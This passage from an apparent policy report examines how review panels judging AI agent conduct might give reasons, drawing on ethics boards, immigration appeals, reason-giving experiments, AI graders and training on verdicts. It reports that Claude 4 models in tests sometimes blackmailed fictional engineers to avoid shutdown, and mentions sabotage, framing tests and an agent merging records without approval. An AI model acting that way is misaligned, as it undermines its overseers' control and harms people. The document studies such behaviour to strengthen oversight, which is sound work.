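Research ethics committees approve most of the studies they review, and American rules require them to give reasons only when they refuse one. A committee's minutes must also record its votes, its basis for requiring changes or rejecting a study, and a summary of how it resolved any controversial issue. An approval may therefore have no written explanation if the members all agreed at once.

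Research ethics boards develop something like case law. The sociologist and historian Laura Stark observed board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) and found that members relied on what she called "local precedents". When a new study resembled one they had already discussed, they tended to treat it the same way. This saved time and kept each board's decisions consistent. But each board had its own precedents, so two conscientious boards could apply the same federal rules and settle into different habits.

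Researchers who run one study at many hospitals can get conflicting verdicts. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting a single observational study to review boards for 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board decided that the study was exempt from review, and another rejected it as too risky. Most of the rest approved it after reviews of varying depth. Conditions at the clinics may have differed somewhat, but hardly enough to justify both an exemption and a rejection.

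Local precedents could explain much of this, although Green's study was not designed to test that. They resemble the past cases that Microsoft's Champs consult. A company with several review teams could end up with several sets of precedents, each of which makes sense to the people who remember how it began. New members would find them harder to understand, because they would learn the precedents without the discussion behind them.

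One remedy is to write the precedents down in a form that other boards can use. In *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (2021), Seykora and colleagues piloted ways to write short summaries of board decisions for future use. A useful summary would need to include the question the board faced, its answer and the reason for that answer. Results alone would show boards that they disagree but wouldn't help them decide who is right. Even good summaries wouldn't make boards agree unless somebody also decided how much weight one board should give to another's ruling.

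### Judging a system that can be retrained

A doctor can testify, hire a lawyer and appeal. The duty to give reasons in *Stefan* rested largely on that right of appeal and on the doctor's interest in working, and an AI agent has neither. Its developer can speak for it but has different interests. The argument from *Honey Rose* applies better to AI agents because it rests on what the public needs to know. The PSA's method also applies better, since it doesn't depend on a complaint from the person who was judged.

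The workload would be manageable, since the PSA receives several times as many decisions a year as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme handles. Authority would be harder to secure. Regulators must send the PSA their panels' decisions, which a court can overturn. A company's internal auditor has only the powers the company grants, and an outside reviewer would need a contract or a law to give it authority.

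Doctors know the code that panels will judge them by. A panel ruling on a new kind of AI conduct may have no such code, in which case it has to explain its decision more fully or admit that it is deciding without a rule.

The biggest difference is that a company can change the system between cases. British health regulators ask separately what happened, whether it was misconduct, whether the person's fitness is impaired now, and what to do about it. A doctor who made a serious mistake years ago may be safe today, so panels look for evidence of insight and improvement. A company might retrain a model, change its instructions or replace it before the panel meets. The billing panel's "acceptable" could mean that the merge was fine, or that it was wrong but the new version asks for approval first.

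Those two clearances would be useful for different lengths of time. A finding that an agent may merge reversible records without approval can guide the next panel whichever model is involved, but a finding that a particular version is safe to run is little guide to its successor. Dr Stefan's panel similarly had to assess her again each time a suspension ended. If the panel answers both questions separately and names the version it examined, the company can keep the finding about merging records when it retrains the model and discard the one about the old version.

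## Whether giving reasons makes decisions more consistent

The Professional Standards Authority asks panels for better reasons mainly so that outsiders can understand and challenge a decision. Giving reasons might also make panels decide similar cases the same way, but the evidence for this is mixed. That evidence comes from experiments on judges and students, changes in how the US government handles immigration appeals, and studies of AI graders that write reasons before they score. None of it involves an AI company's review panel.

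### Measuring consistency

The simplest measure of consistency is how often two panels would disagree about the same case. Suppose a company could show the billing log to a very large number of panels, and a share p of them would clear the agent. If two panels are picked at random, the probability that the first clears the agent and the second refuses is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 this is 0.42, so a company that asked for a second opinion would get a different answer 42 per cent of the time, even though most panels would clear the agent. The probability of disagreement peaks at 0.5 when panels are evenly split, and falls to 0.18 when nine in ten would clear the agent.

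The share p is defined for a single case, so it can't be inferred from a company's overall clearance rate. A company that clears 70 per cent of its projects may have panels that agree about every one, if 70 per cent are clearly acceptable and the rest clearly unacceptable. The only way to find out whether panels agree is to give the same cases to panels that haven't conferred, much as Green's team did with 43 ethics boards.

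Raw agreement also looks better than it is when panels clear nearly everything. In this invented example, two panels judge the same 100 cases.

| | Panel B clears | Panel B refuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel A clears | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Panel A refuses | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cases. But two panels that each cleared 90 per cent of cases at random would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from psychology, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

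kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The figure is low because the panels often disagreed about which cases to refuse. Of the 15 cases that at least one panel refused, both refused only five. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each panel had cleared half the cases and the two panels had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.8. A company that compares kappa before and after it starts requiring reasons therefore needs a similar mix of cases in both periods.

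Two panels can agree with each other while both drift over time. In the OLMo exercise, a second panel using the same shifting prize rules would have changed its verdicts at the same times as the first. To detect drift, a company would have to resubmit old cases with the names changed and check whether they get the same verdicts.

Agreement scores also miss errors that every panel makes. If all reviewers accepted a model's claim that its target was simulated, kappa could be 1 while every clearance was wrong. Detecting such a bias requires an outside standard, such as what happened to the people affected. Reducing bias is therefore different from increasing consistency, and most of the experiments on giving reasons measured bias.

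### What a written reason could change

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe two ways that giving reasons might improve a judge's decision. Writing the reasons down should make judges deliberate more, and knowing that others will read them should make judges more careful to follow the law. A member of the billing panel who simply liked how quickly the agent fixed the report might notice, when trying to write this down, that speed has little to do with whether the agent should have asked first.

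But careful panels can still reach opposite verdicts. One might think hard about whether the AI had permission and refuse to clear its action, while another thinks equally hard about whether the action was reversible and clears it. Careful thought would reduce disagreement caused by haste or irritation, but not disagreement caused by different standards.

A third effect could reduce that part too. Once a panel has written down its reason, the next panel can compare its own case with it, and would have to follow the reason, distinguish the case or openly disagree. This works only if the later panel reads the written reason, and if that reason is the one that actually moved the first panel. This effect matters most to a company with several panels, and experiments have tested it least.

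### Judges who wrote before deciding

The most direct test used serving judges in China. In the first of three studies in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, Liu (2018) gave some judges a stimulus designed to create negative feelings towards the defendant. Some judges had to write down their reasons before deciding, while others decided straight away. The stimulus had significantly less influence on those who wrote first.

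This suggests that giving reasons may make decisions more consistent, because real judges don't all dislike the same people. If irritation affects one judge and not another, weakening its influence should bring their verdicts closer. However, Liu measured the influence of the stimulus, not how often two judges agreed.

In the second study, a compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so writing may have helped mainly by slowing the judges down. If so, a company might get much of the benefit by requiring panels to wait an hour before voting, but later panels would have no written reasons to read.

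In the third study, Liu examined cases where someone else writes the reasons, as when an American judge decides and a law clerk drafts the opinion. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases. If that holds for panels that rule on AI conduct, a panel that votes and then has its staff or a language model draft the explanation could do worse than one that gives no explanation. Its file would look as thorough as if the members had written the reasons themselves before voting.

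The reasons judges write aren't necessarily the real reasons for their decisions. In further experiments with Chinese judges, described in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that judges influenced by things they should have ignored could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Leaving out a real reason isn't always improper. Chinese judges aren't allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent matters little to them. Yet when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) watched judges work through a realistic case, precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly. The judges spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and usually read the cases first, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons.

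A later panel that relied on such reasons would compare its case with the wrong features of the old one. So the evidence supports making panel members write before they vote more strongly than treating what they write as an accurate record. Liu's judges also decided alone. Panel members who argue with each other may already get some of the benefit of writing, or may persuade each other to make the same mistake.

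### When scrutiny helps and when it backfires

Psychologists have studied how people judge when they know they may have to justify their judgement to someone, a condition called accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people decided than about what they decided.

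Companies could easily fail these conditions. If panel members know that senior management wants the product released, they can save effort by adopting the view they expect management to hold. Every panel might then clear the product, which would raise agreement for a bad reason. If members learn only after their verdict that they must explain it, they tend to defend what they have already decided. The British doctors' panels had a better arrangement, because they knew from the start that a court might read their reasons.

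Accountability can also make people use too much information. In studies of the "dilution effect", irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones on people's judgments. The effect is stronger when people are held accountable, apparently because they try to consider everything. A billing panel anxious to seem thorough might let the number of merged records or the agent's polite tone distract it from whether the agent had permission.

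Outside the laboratory, audiences have their own interests. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress what was socially acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate information. A later review, Hall (2015), cites research linking accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

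For an AI panel, who reads the reasons may therefore matter about as much as having to write them. An internal auditor who checks whether the panel considered the strongest objection comes close to the good audience Lerner and Tetlock describe, much closer than a product team whose release date depends on the verdict.

### When analysing reasons makes judgement worse

People do some tasks better without explaining themselves. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated the jams, and 0.11 for those who first analysed why they felt as they did.

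In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike. A long checklist could create the second problem for a panel.

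The jam result occurs because people rely on features that are easy to put into words. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* describes these features as salient but irrelevant. A taster may find it easier to mention lumps than to describe the balance of flavours. Similarly, it is easier to write "there was a backup" than to describe an experienced engineer's sense that the agent was behaving oddly throughout the session.

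Someone tasting jam owes nobody a reason, and experts provide a reasonable benchmark for quality. A panel reviewing an AI agent is supposed to apply a standard that other people can use, so an engineer's unexplained unease is of limited value even if it is usually right. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also cautioned that a change of attitude after introspection isn't harmful in itself, since the new attitude may be better informed. The jam study is a warning for judgements that rest on trained perception, such as whether an image looks sexualized, but it is less relevant to whether an agent had permission.

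A panel can partly protect itself by having members privately record a first impression before they write their analysis. If the analysis reverses that impression, they can discuss why. This keeps a record of the engineer's unease without making it a reason for the verdict.

### Immigration appeals without opinions

The largest real-world case comes from American immigration law. Immigration judges decide whether people must leave the country, and the losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department. In 1999 the department let a single Board member affirm a judge's ruling without writing an opinion. In 2002 it required this whenever a case met certain conditions, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026).

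Under those conditions, the member must find that the result was correct and that any errors were harmless or immaterial. Either precedent must also directly control the issues, with no novel facts, or the issues must be too insubstantial to warrant an opinion. The order approves the result but not necessarily the judge's reasoning, much like the summary affirmance in *Mandel*.

A 2003 study for the American Bar Association found that the Board ruled for about one in four immigrants who appealed before the changes and about one in ten afterwards. The share of Board decisions that people challenged in federal court then rose from around 5 per cent to around 25 per cent. *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions* (Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin, 2005) examined that surge.

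It is hard to tell whether the missing opinions caused both changes, because too much else changed at once. The department cut the Board from 23 seats to 11, and the members who left had tended to favour immigrants more than those who stayed. Single members took over most of the work of three-member panels. The Board also lost its power to reconsider facts afresh and could overturn a judge's findings only if they were clearly wrong, which alone would make appeals harder to win. Court cases may also have risen because a challenge can delay deportation, or because lawyers became used to filing them.

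The two figures also don't measure consistency. A Board that affirmed every ruling would be consistent in its own verdicts but would leave in place any inconsistency among the judges below it.

Asylum decisions varied greatly from judge to judge. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions at every level of the system, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88 per cent. If clerks assigned these cases at random, the two judges would have disagreed on at least 83 per cent of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, could not have exceeded about 0.01, even if the more lenient judge would have granted asylum to every Colombian the stricter judge accepted.

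*Refugee Roulette* found that an applicant's chance of winning asylum was strongly related to whether they had a lawyer, the judge's sex, and the judge's work before appointment. Female judges granted asylum in 54 per cent of cases and male judges in 37 per cent. The link with lawyers is harder to interpret because lawyers may choose stronger cases, but that can't explain a difference between judges who draw from the same pool.

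These immigration judges had to give reasons. The two in Miami presumably explained their decisions for years and stayed more than 80 points apart, which is the best evidence in this episode that giving reasons doesn't by itself make decisions consistent. Asylum cases often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant, and a judge can write an adequate explanation for either answer. Someone has to compare the explanations and settle which standard is right, and a Board doesn't do that when it affirms without an opinion.

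The time savings were also less clear than they first seemed. The Justice Department credits the early changes with a 50 per cent rise in the Board's productivity in the 2001 fiscal year. But its inspector general found in 2012 that appeals decided by one member took an average of 372 days from start to finish, and those decided by three took 361. The agency had reported 54 and 76 days, respectively, because it started counting late. Much of the delay evidently came from something other than writing opinions.

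### The 2026 changes to those appeals

By the end of the 2025 fiscal year the Board had 202,946 pending appeals, up from 37,285 ten years earlier. In February 2026 the department issued a rule that made dismissal the default. A single member would dismiss each appeal "without further consideration" unless that member referred it to the whole Board and a majority voted, within ten days of filing, to hear it.

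The day before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge struck down its default dismissal of appeals and its cut in the appeal deadline from 30 days to 10. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia based its ruling on the department's failure to ask for public comments first, and did not decide whether default dismissal was lawful. The older system therefore stayed in place. It allows summary dismissal only on listed grounds, such as a late appeal or one that gives no reasons (Sury, *New BIA Procedural Rules*, 2026).

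The department then considered 1,615 comments and published a final rule on 17 November with what it called "minor changes", as quoted in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The rule restores default dismissal and the ten-day deadline for most appeals, according to the immigration lawyer Brian Lerner's *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (2026). It takes effect on 17 December 2026. The department maintains that summary dismissal doesn't stop the Board from examining the file, Valdez reports in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* (2026).

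These dismissals will formally have reasons. Under the February text, the Board adopts the immigration judge's decision, which then "articulates the rationale for removal" for any reviewing court. An affirmance without opinion did not adopt the judge's reasoning. Still, if two judges refuse similar applicants on conflicting grounds, the Board could adopt both explanations in the same week. A court would know which reasons to review, but couldn't tell from them whether anyone on the Board had compared the two decisions.

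The new deadline applies only to decisions issued from 17 December, so researchers will be able to compare cases from just before and just after that date. The judges and applicants should be much the same. But researchers will have trouble isolating the effect of default dismissal, because applicants will also have less time to appeal and will lose any argument they leave out of the first form.

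An AI company could end up with a similar system without planning to. If an automated monitor reviews every run and a human panel reviews only the runs the panel votes to take up, the monitor's explanation becomes the company's reason in all the others. The monitor's errors would be easy to miss, because the panel's small set of decisions might be very consistent.

### AI graders that explain before they score

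Language models now do much of the routine judging of other models' work, as the monitor in AISI's cheating tests did. They are convenient for studying the effects of giving reasons because the same model can judge the same answer hundreds of times, with and without writing its reasons first.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Zijun Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a grader that writes principles for each question, uses them to criticise the answers, and then gives scores. They first asked existing models to write their own principles, which barely improved accuracy. Accuracy rose when they kept only principles that had led to correct scores and supplied those to the model. The researchers could pick out the good principles only because they already knew the right answers, which an AI panel facing a new kind of conduct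 does not.

After training, the DeepSeek grader improved further when it judged each question many times and combined the scores. Each run could write somewhat different principles, so a single run was less reliable than the combined scores. A company may therefore file one run's explanation as the reason for a verdict when another run of the same grader would have given a different one.

Chenxi Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained for consistency more directly in *J1* (2025). Graders that compare two answers often choose differently when the order is reversed. The training rewarded the grader for reasoning that led to the correct choice in both orders. Here too the reward depended on the verdict, so the training didn't ensure that the written reasons were the ones behind the verdict.

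Reasoning in writing before scoring can also make judgements worse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi studied the probabilities that language models assign to each possible score when grading. Averaging the scores, weighted by those probabilities, gave better judgements than taking the most likely score. When the model reasoned in writing first, the probabilities tended to bunch around one score, and performance often got worse.

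Writing reasons before a verdict can hide a grader's uncertainty. A grader that judges the billing merge immediately might give "acceptable" a probability of 60 per cent, which shows the company that the case is close. If the grader writes a paragraph first, it may argue for one side and then give that side 99 per cent. Another run could argue for the other side just as confidently. If 60 per cent of runs end in "acceptable", two runs will disagree 48 per cent of the time, by the same formula as for human panels, although each looks almost certain on its own. Running the grader twenty times and reporting the split would show the uncertainty again.

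A company can also make a grader give the same verdict on the same file every time by having it always choose the most likely next word. This doesn't make the grader more accurate, and a small change in the file's wording might still flip the verdict. Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Graders that share so many errors can have a high kappa and the same bias.

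Nobody has properly measured how much one panel's written reasons help the next panel decide consistently, but it would not be hard to test. A company could give the same cases to pairs of panels under four conditions: a verdict only, a compulsory wait, reasons written privately before the vote, and reasons that the second panel reads before it decides. Detecting a fall in disagreement from 42 to 32 per cent would take roughly 360 cases in each condition, if each condition used different cases. That would be easy with AI graders but a lot of work for human panels, since Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team handles only about 450 cases a year. To reduce the work, a company could use short invented cases and reuse them across conditions.

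## What models learn from verdicts used as training labels

A company can teach a model to copy its panel's verdicts without anyone writing down the panel's rule. It could train an AI grader on old case files, or train an agent to act in ways the panel would have cleared. The verdicts serve as labels, and the model must extend their pattern to cases the panel never saw.

### From a ruling to changed behaviour

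Suppose the billing company has a few thousand agent logs, each marked "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The simplest method is to discard the unacceptable logs and fine-tune the agent on the rest, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text and commands. The agent may copy anything the acceptable logs have in common, including features the panel never thought about. If most of them begin with a polite greeting, the agent will probably learn to greet people.

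Another common method uses a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request and have an annotator label the better one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

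If response A scores 2 points more than response B, the reward model's predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behaviour. Neither step uses the annotator's reason for preferring A.

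The annotators may not have had much of a rule either. Buyl and colleagues note that, for one widely used dataset, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers.

Some companies also train on cases that came up for review. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company use conversations flagged for Trust & Safety review to train models for its Trust and Safety team. A later version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, lets Anthropic use flagged conversations for "model improvement" even if the user has opted out of training. The listed purposes include detecting harmful content, enforcing policies and advancing safety research. These clauses cover the text of the conversations. They don't show that reviewers' verdicts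 are also used in training, or that any company trains on a review board's rulings. But ordinary preference labels, like accepted and rejected red-team reports, have much the same form as an unexplained ruling, so experiments on them are useful here.

### Counting the rules that fit

The billing panel might consider three safeguards when an agent changes live data: approval from a person, a working backup, and a trial run on test data. If the panel clears an agent that had all three and refuses one that had none, its verdicts leave six other combinations undecided, such as approval and a backup but no trial run. A complete rule must either clear or refuse each of the six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules are consistent with the two verdicts.

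Many of the 64 rules make little sense. One would clear an agent that had only a backup but refuse an agent that had a backup and approval. If we assume that adding a safeguard can never turn a clearance into a refusal, 18 rules remain. They include requiring all three safeguards, requiring any two, requiring only approval, and requiring approval plus one of the others. The assumption is usually reasonable, though a particularist like Dancy would expect exceptions.

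| What the panel adds to its two verdicts | Rules that still fit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 |
| A thousand more clearances of agents with all three safeguards | 18 |
| A clearance of an agent with approval and a backup only | 13 |
| A refusal of an agent with approval and a backup only | 5 |
| The statement "approval is enough by itself" | 5 |
| The rule "clear the agent if, and only if, a person approved the change" | 1 |

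The thousand extra clearances would make a model very confident about agents with all three safeguards. They would provide no information about the other six combinations, because all 18 rules already predict those clearances. One refusal of an agent with two safeguards eliminates 13 of the 18 rules.

The number of labels needed also depends on the panel's rule. If only approval matters, two verdicts are enough: the panel clears an agent that has only approval and refuses one that has only the other two safeguards. If the panel requires any two safeguards, a model needs verdicts on all six combinations of one or two safeguards. A rule that requires any five of ten safeguards takes 462 verdicts, each on a specific combination. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team reviews about that many cases in a year.

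Real files seldom contain the cases that would show a model which safeguards matter to the panel. Developers who want a clearance will learn to include every safeguard they can, and few will submit an agent with only one to see whether it passes. A model will therefore learn less from new verdicts as developers get better at predicting them.

Judges have the same difficulty when precedent supports several rules equally well. Caputo says they choose among them by considering things like justice, policy or principle. A model trained on the panel's file will also treat an agent with two safeguards in some particular way, but the company may not find out how until such an agent turns up.

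### Labels that follow different rules

The count of 18 is valid only if every verdict in the file followed the same rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested how much labellers' agreement depends on having a detailed rule. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

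| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's measure of agreement to more than two raters. The short definition of hate speech produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. Adding one sentence of principle may therefore not fix a panel's labels. If "agents must respect the user's authority" leaves as much room for interpretation as that definition did, reviewers may well go on applying their own views.

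Röttger and colleagues concluded that how strict labelling guidelines should be depends on what the dataset is for. A researcher who wants to know how people's views differ should encourage labellers to use their own judgement, while a company that wants a model to apply one policy needs labels that follow that policy. Röttger and colleagues criticized datasets that neither record differences of opinion in a usable way nor teach a consistent rule.

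A company might try to avoid disagreement by having labellers report only facts and then applying the rule by computer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this produces different verdicts. They invented four simple codes, each prohibiting three features, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. For each code they collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each of two conditions.

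In one condition, people only reported whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the other condition, people saw the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision. The two methods should logically have given the same result, but the first found more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

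The difference remained even when people in the factual condition were told what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. For example, they might hesitate to call a medium-sized dog "large" if its owner could have to give it up as a result.

Models trained on the two kinds of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on factual labels found more violations than people did when they judged directly. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

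This affects the earlier suggestion that a panel record separate answers on authority, reversibility and harm. If junior staff fill in those answers from the log without knowing the rule, a model trained on the resulting verdicts could be stricter than the panel. The panel can avoid this by giving both the verdict and the separate answers itself. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the order in which people gave the verdict and the features made no significant difference. Nobody knows whether reviewers would give an AI agent the same benefit of the doubt as a dog owner, and a company might not want them to.

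Later work has tried to keep each label linked to its rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to an item, even when they had good guidelines, and proposes storing the guideline with the label. Other developers have replaced the human annotator with a model that applies written principles. In Anthropic's early version, which Buyl and colleagues describe, the model drew one principle from a list each time it compared two responses. Each label was therefore based on a known principle, but the procedure did not specify which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

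### Which rule a model learns

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models on labels that fitted two rules. They invented a shipping office where a model assigns crews to trading runs. The model could follow a charter, which shares out the work among qualified crews and never mentions cost, or it could pick the cheapest crew. Both rules led to the same choice in all 8,192 training examples.

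Before this training, one copy of the model was trained on a large set of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then tested both copies on cases where the two rules led to different choices. The copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, while the other chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Both copies had the same examples in the later training, so the difference came entirely from the documents.

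The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the rules disagreed and the label went against what the model had read. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent in one copy, and profit-seeking fell from 92 to 46 per cent in the other. As in the counting example, a few cases that separate the rules can matter more than thousands that don't. If only 2 per cent of cases separate two rules and a careless reviewer decides them, those verdicts could determine what the model learns.

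The company might not notice, because the copy that had switched to cheap crews still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment, a model that reasons in writing often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew. Asking a trained model which rule it follows is therefore a poor test. A company has to observe what the model does in cases where the candidate rules would lead to different choices.

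The shipping office is much simpler than an AI company's case files, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. The exact percentages could change with another model or random start, though the reversal appeared across several model sizes and amounts of text.

### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

The most direct comparison between verdicts and reasons comes from Anthropic. In tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers when the models were about to be shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop this. The researchers generated similar scenarios in which an AI could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, collected a Claude model's responses, and had another model judge whether each response avoided the unethical option. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the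 transcripts that passed.

This is close to training on unexplained clearances, and it worked poorly. The average misconduct rate across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. These responses also had to pass the judge, but they contained more explicit reasoning about ethics.

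| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Transcripts that passed the judge | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Transcripts that passed and contained more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

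In the last dataset, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of close imitations of the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act, at hand. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

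Old verdicts can carry over badly to a new kind of case. The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic was then using in ordinary training, and this did even worse than the judge. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these scenarios. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used ordinary conversations, whereas the tests involved agents that could act.

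For a panel, the main weakness of this evidence is that the reasons came from Claude explaining its own conduct or advising a user, not from reviewers explaining their verdicts. The extra instructions may also have improved the responses in ways other than adding reasons, since some told the model to be transparent or to defer to people. But the judge had passed every transcript in both 30-million-token sets, so the difference between 15 and 3 per cent can't have come from the verdicts.

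Reasons don't always help this much. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, including why they reject the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose wrongly. Both copies then received training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but no safety training. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. But when tested as agents, the two were indistinguishable on average, and the copy trained on wrong choices behaved better on one benchmark of concern for human well-being.

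Part of the difference may be that OpenAI used stories and articles about other AIs, while Anthropic's best small dataset consisted of the assistant's own answers. The later training also differed, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Anthropic did find that training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and that the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later harmlessness training.

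A stated rule also works less well without cases. The charter in the shipping experiment had seven clauses. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but included only five in the training examples, which this time clearly favoured the charter. The models learned those five almost perfectly. The largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a copy trained without documents about them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank further when the documents gave plain descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples. In another experiment, with an invented programming language, training on examples of half the rules made the models follow the other half less often.

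So a model that has read a stated rule may still not apply it, even though the rule allows only one answer. Kutasov and colleagues also found that principles and demonstrations worked best together. This gives a panel whose rulings might become training data a reason to publish its rule with several decided cases, including some where the closest alternative rule would lead to a different verdict.

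Scores without explanations may also teach more than the first Anthropic result suggests, if the cases are varied enough. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to train OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. The study did not compare training on scores with training on reasons, so it can't show which would have worked better on the same scenarios.

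### Recovering a rule from the labels

A company that has only verdicts can try to infer the principles behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for doing this with pairs of responses. A language model is shown each pair and its label, and suggests principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and checks how often each principle picks the response that the annotator preferred. It drops principles that pick the wrong response more often than the right one or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. The best of the remaining principles form a short constitution.

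The best test of the constitution is whether it predicts verdicts that the program hasn't seen. Findeis and colleagues took human preferences between AI answers, reversed every label, and recovered principles from 65 pairs. They then had GPT-4o use the resulting constitution to label 65 other pairs. GPT-4o matched 66 per cent of the reversed labels, compared with 27 per cent when it chose the answer it considered better. The constitution had evidently captured something about the labels that GPT-4o would not have supplied by itself.

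The constitution gave no improvement on the original labels, because GPT-4o already agreed with most people's preferences. A company could easily misread a similar result. If a model predicts 85 per cent of new verdicts both with and without the company's recovered rule, the rule has not improved its predictions. The company should also compare the rule's accuracy with that of the simplest possible guess. If a panel clears nine cases in ten, always guessing "clear" is right 90 per cent of the time.

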